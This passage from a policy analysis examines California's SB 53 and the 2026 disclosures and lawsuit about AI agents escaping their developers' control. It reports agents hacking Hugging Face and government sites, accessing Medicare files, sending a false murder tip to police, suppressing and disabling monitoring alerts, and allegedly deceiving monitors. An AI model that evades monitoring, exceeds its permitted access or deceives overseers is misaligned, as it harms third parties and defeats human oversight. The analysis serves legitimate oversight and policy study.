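The details of the Medicare, Wikimedia and Philadelphia cases are less certain than the rest. They come mainly from AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter written from the view that the press exaggerates such incidents. It reports that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare access after 84 days, but it is unclear whether that count starts on the day of the access or the day OpenAI noticed it. If it starts on the day of the access, OpenAI told Australia between 24 August and 22 September, and may have found out only shortly before. Otherwise, the company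 waited almost three months after noticing.

The Philadelphia case has clearer dates. Anthropic's model was interacting with randomly selected websites in an automated test when it claimed to know something about an unsolved killing. The tip went into a spam filter. Anthropic noticed two to three months later and told the police nine days after that. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report the incidents it covers. If it had covered this one, Anthropic would have met the deadline, even though the police heard at least 68 days after the event. The 48-hour deadline that California's expert panel proposed in November would have cut the nine days to two, but it would not have shortened the months before Anthropic noticed.

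The US government websites belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI found these incidents by reviewing its models' past activity, and would presumably have missed them otherwise.

By July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models. KQED cautioned at the time that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might also have had failures that they had not disclosed. By November, Meta had also said that its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Meta's incident may have happened after July, but its earlier silence was a poor guide to what it would later disclose.

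### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident if a model's loss of control or the theft of its weights injures somebody, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer in certain ways. The accounts of the six incidents include no injuries and no damage near the law's $1 billion threshold, so only deception could have made a report due.

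State officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED gives two reasons: the attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The exclusion for tests may not apply here, because it concerns tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. California's lawsuit, as quoted by the Associated Press, now alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If the agents did this in July, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, a report might have been due after all. But the quoted sentence describes OpenAI's models in general, and nobody has established that it applies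 to this attack.

No published evidence shows the kind of deception the law covers in the other five incidents. Anthropic probably did not have to report its three breaches, and OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare files, the Wikimedia edits or its agents' behaviour on the federal websites. The model did lie in the false tip, but to the public, not to its developer.

A better candidate for a mandatory report is an event OpenAI disclosed in early October, which did not involve an outside system. Agents that OpenAI used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, apparently outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour. Even so, a report was due only if the agents had used deception and the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to judge both points itself. If it filed a report, the state has not made that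 public.

### Ignorance, a narrow duty and concealment

OpenAI's ignorance explains much of the delay. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. NPR reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

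Even if OpenAI had noticed all of these incidents immediately, most or all of them would have fallen outside its narrow duty to report to the state. Newsom's September order therefore asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

OpenAI had already called for changes to the law in August, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. It wanted developers to be required to monitor models in training or testing for "serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and the Medicare files probably would too. The Wikimedia edits and the false murder tip probably would not, because neither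 seems to have exposed anything confidential. A monitoring duty would reduce developers' ignorance, but the state would hear more only if developers also had to report what they found.

Concealment is the hardest of the three to establish. OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But a long gap between an event and its disclosure does not prove that anyone hid it. The gap has to be split at the moment when the developer found out:

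delay in telling = time to notice + time to speak after noticing

A company can conceal an incident only after noticing it. The delay after noticing can be calculated for two of the six incidents, and was one day for Hugging Face and nine days for Philadelphia. Neither delay looks like a cover-up. But these two incidents may not be typical, since a company is more likely to publish the date it noticed a problem if it acted quickly afterwards.

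California has not settled on one explanation either. According to its complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Better monitoring would address the problem if OpenAI missed the signs, but not if it saw them and failed to act.

### The lawsuit of 16 November

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the 31-page complaint accuses the company of deficient safety procedures and of misleading the public about them. The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous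 and tested them in a flawed environment. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The state makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but may not know first-hand. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the count comes from the company itself and does not refer to 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might be an attack on another company or an agent's use of a forbidden tool that harmed nobody.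 Bonta's office blurred this distinction when it announced the suit. It called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the big AI developers have found in their own systems. He said the company had, since July, published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI denies stonewalling the state, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. It says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes this,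 citing the access to the Australian portal in June.

### How to read the figure of 80

A company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures to an office investigating it. If the complaint reports the admission correctly, the figure is therefore good evidence that OpenAI knows of at least that many events it would describe as losses of control.

OpenAI's count of 80 losses of control is weak evidence of how often its agents escape. If the company ran 100,000 tests, the rate would be one in 1,250, but if it ran ten million, the rate would be one in 125,000. The count also depends on how thoroughly the company looked for incidents. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the summer, and each newly found incident adds to the total. A competitor that had never done such a review might honestly report only three incidents.

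As far as the public record shows, the state did not get this figure through its SB 53 reporting system. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into security incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI gave the figure to an office that could take it to court, but the complaint does not make clear whether the company did so in answer to a subpoena or at one of its briefings.

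Even so, the state learned little beyond the total. It describes what it received as public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that, according to Bonta's office, the scope of the problem remains unclear because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The total is almost impossible to check without details. An investigator who knew the date and target of each incident could ask the targets what they had recorded, and could tell which of the 80 incidents were serious.

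The lawsuit may produce those details. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened", and that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Myrow adds that the public will probably see the evidence only if the parties do not settle first.

The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide inquiry, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) had already ordered the company to appear in August as part of a deceptive trade practices investigation. All these authorities are using general powers that they would have even if no state had passed a law on frontier AI.

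### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a small non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog of the AI industry, found what may be a breach of SB 53 without a subpoena, by comparing documents OpenAI had published. In September it accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

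In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow. In it, the company undertook to assess each new model in four categories of risk and to assign it a tier from one to three in each. The categories are:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Each tier commits OpenAI to particular precautions, but the company published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

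OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed these models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit specific legal requirements. The Midas Project responds that the older framework does not include an assessment for loss of control.

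This is a real gap if the Midas Project describes the older framework correctly, because an assessment of hacking ability does not show whether a model will stay within its instructions. The model in question soon failed in this way. According to OpenAI, a version of GPT-5.6 took part in the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks after the preview. If OpenAI had published a tier for loss of control in June, readers could have compared it with what the model did in July.

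Outsiders cannot tell from the missing tiers what happened inside the company. OpenAI may never have assessed the models for loss of control, or it may have assigned tiers and not published them. It may also have believed in good faith that its older assessments met the requirement. A court might treat these possibilities very differently, and telling them apart requires internal records.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI faces at most $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does. For a company of OpenAI's size, the fine would matter less than a finding that it had broken the law.

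The charge was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, and other developers may conclude that promising less is safer. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its most recent index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development in certain circumstances. Competition alone could explain this, but SB 53 gives companies another reason to promise less, because it punishes broken promises and sets few minimum standards.

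### What it costs to publish bad news

Developers also published damaging statements about themselves in 2026 that no known statutory report required. How much a reader can learn from such an admission depends on what the company had to lose by making it.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. Because of this rating, OpenAI limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September. OpenAI still released the model that same month.

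The Critical rating is also evidence to customers that the model is extremely capable. A company that wants to find flaws in its own software may prefer the developer whose model is best at finding them. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has opened another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers after it discovered 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. The rating is still informative, because customers would soon notice if a weak model received it. But it is not much evidence that OpenAI will admit to problems when doing so has no commercial benefit.

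OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face had no such upside, since the company had to say that it had lost control of its own agents. But silence would also have been risky. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and had already published an account, so investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of discovery was high, so confessing was the better choice even for a company that cared only about its own interests.

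The false murder tip was nearly the opposite case. Discovery was unlikely, because no person had read the tip and the police might never have traced it to Anthropic. But the harm was also slight, and the main consequence was sharp criticism from the city over the delay. American firms that disclosed their own environmental violations likewise mostly disclosed minor ones.

The October statement about disabled monitors is the best evidence of candour among these examples. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that agents inside the company could switch off its monitoring, and outsiders would have struggled to find out. A company whose monitors worked well would be very unlikely to publish this, so the statement is strong evidence of a real weakness. In November, OpenAI followed it with research showing that more capable models were harder to supervise.

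The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited both publications in the lawsuit, the first within about six weeks of its publication. He had good reason to cite them, because they bear on whether OpenAI's safety assurances were true. But lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed that a candid research report can become evidence against its publisher. Even if every allegation is correct, OpenAI's complaint that the state singled it out has some merit, because a state can sue only over incidents it knows about.

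The direct financial cost may be modest. California is suing two OpenAI entities and seeking $2,500 per violation from each. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more. Restrictions on testing could cost even more. According to AI Central, OpenAI had already paused the training of its most advanced models and moved 5–10% of its computing power to safety monitoring, though its commercial products kept running.

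On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. Its disclosures about the federal websites and the disabled monitors followed within about three weeks. If OpenAI publishes fewer such findings after November, the reason may be either safer agents or more cautious lawyers.

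California could encourage AI developers to report incidents quickly and in full by offering them protection similar to that of American pilots, who normally escape a fine if they promptly report an inadvertent mistake. The state would have to keep the penalties for hiding an incident and for careless testing. Otherwise a developer could run a dangerous test and avoid a penalty by reporting the damage.

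### What the state has and the public does not

Developers send their incident reports and internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state did not appear to have published any count of these filings by late November 2026. Outsiders therefore do not know how many companies have filed, whether any filed an incident report, or whether OpenAI voluntarily told Cal OES about Hugging Face.

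The state may share incident reports outside that office with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. It must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters notes that legislators may receive redacted versions. A legislator who wants to know whether SB 53 works could therefore see more than a journalist can, but the redactions might remove the information needed to judge the law.

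The first anonymised public summary, due from January 2027, will cover only critical safety incidents. If none of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control met that definition, the summary could accurately report zero incidents for the year. A number above zero would mean that at least one developer had judged an event serious enough to meet the law's high threshold, but readers might not be able to tell whether the event had hurt someone or involved a model deceiving its developer.

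The Office of Emergency Services could already learn something about how useful its files are by looking for each known incident in developers' internal-use summaries, as researchers did with hospital bills and nursing-home falls. A large developer on the three-month schedule would have owed about three summaries by November, and several of the known incidents happened in the months they cover. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a missing incident would not prove a violation, but it would give the office a reason to ask the developer when it first knew of the incident.
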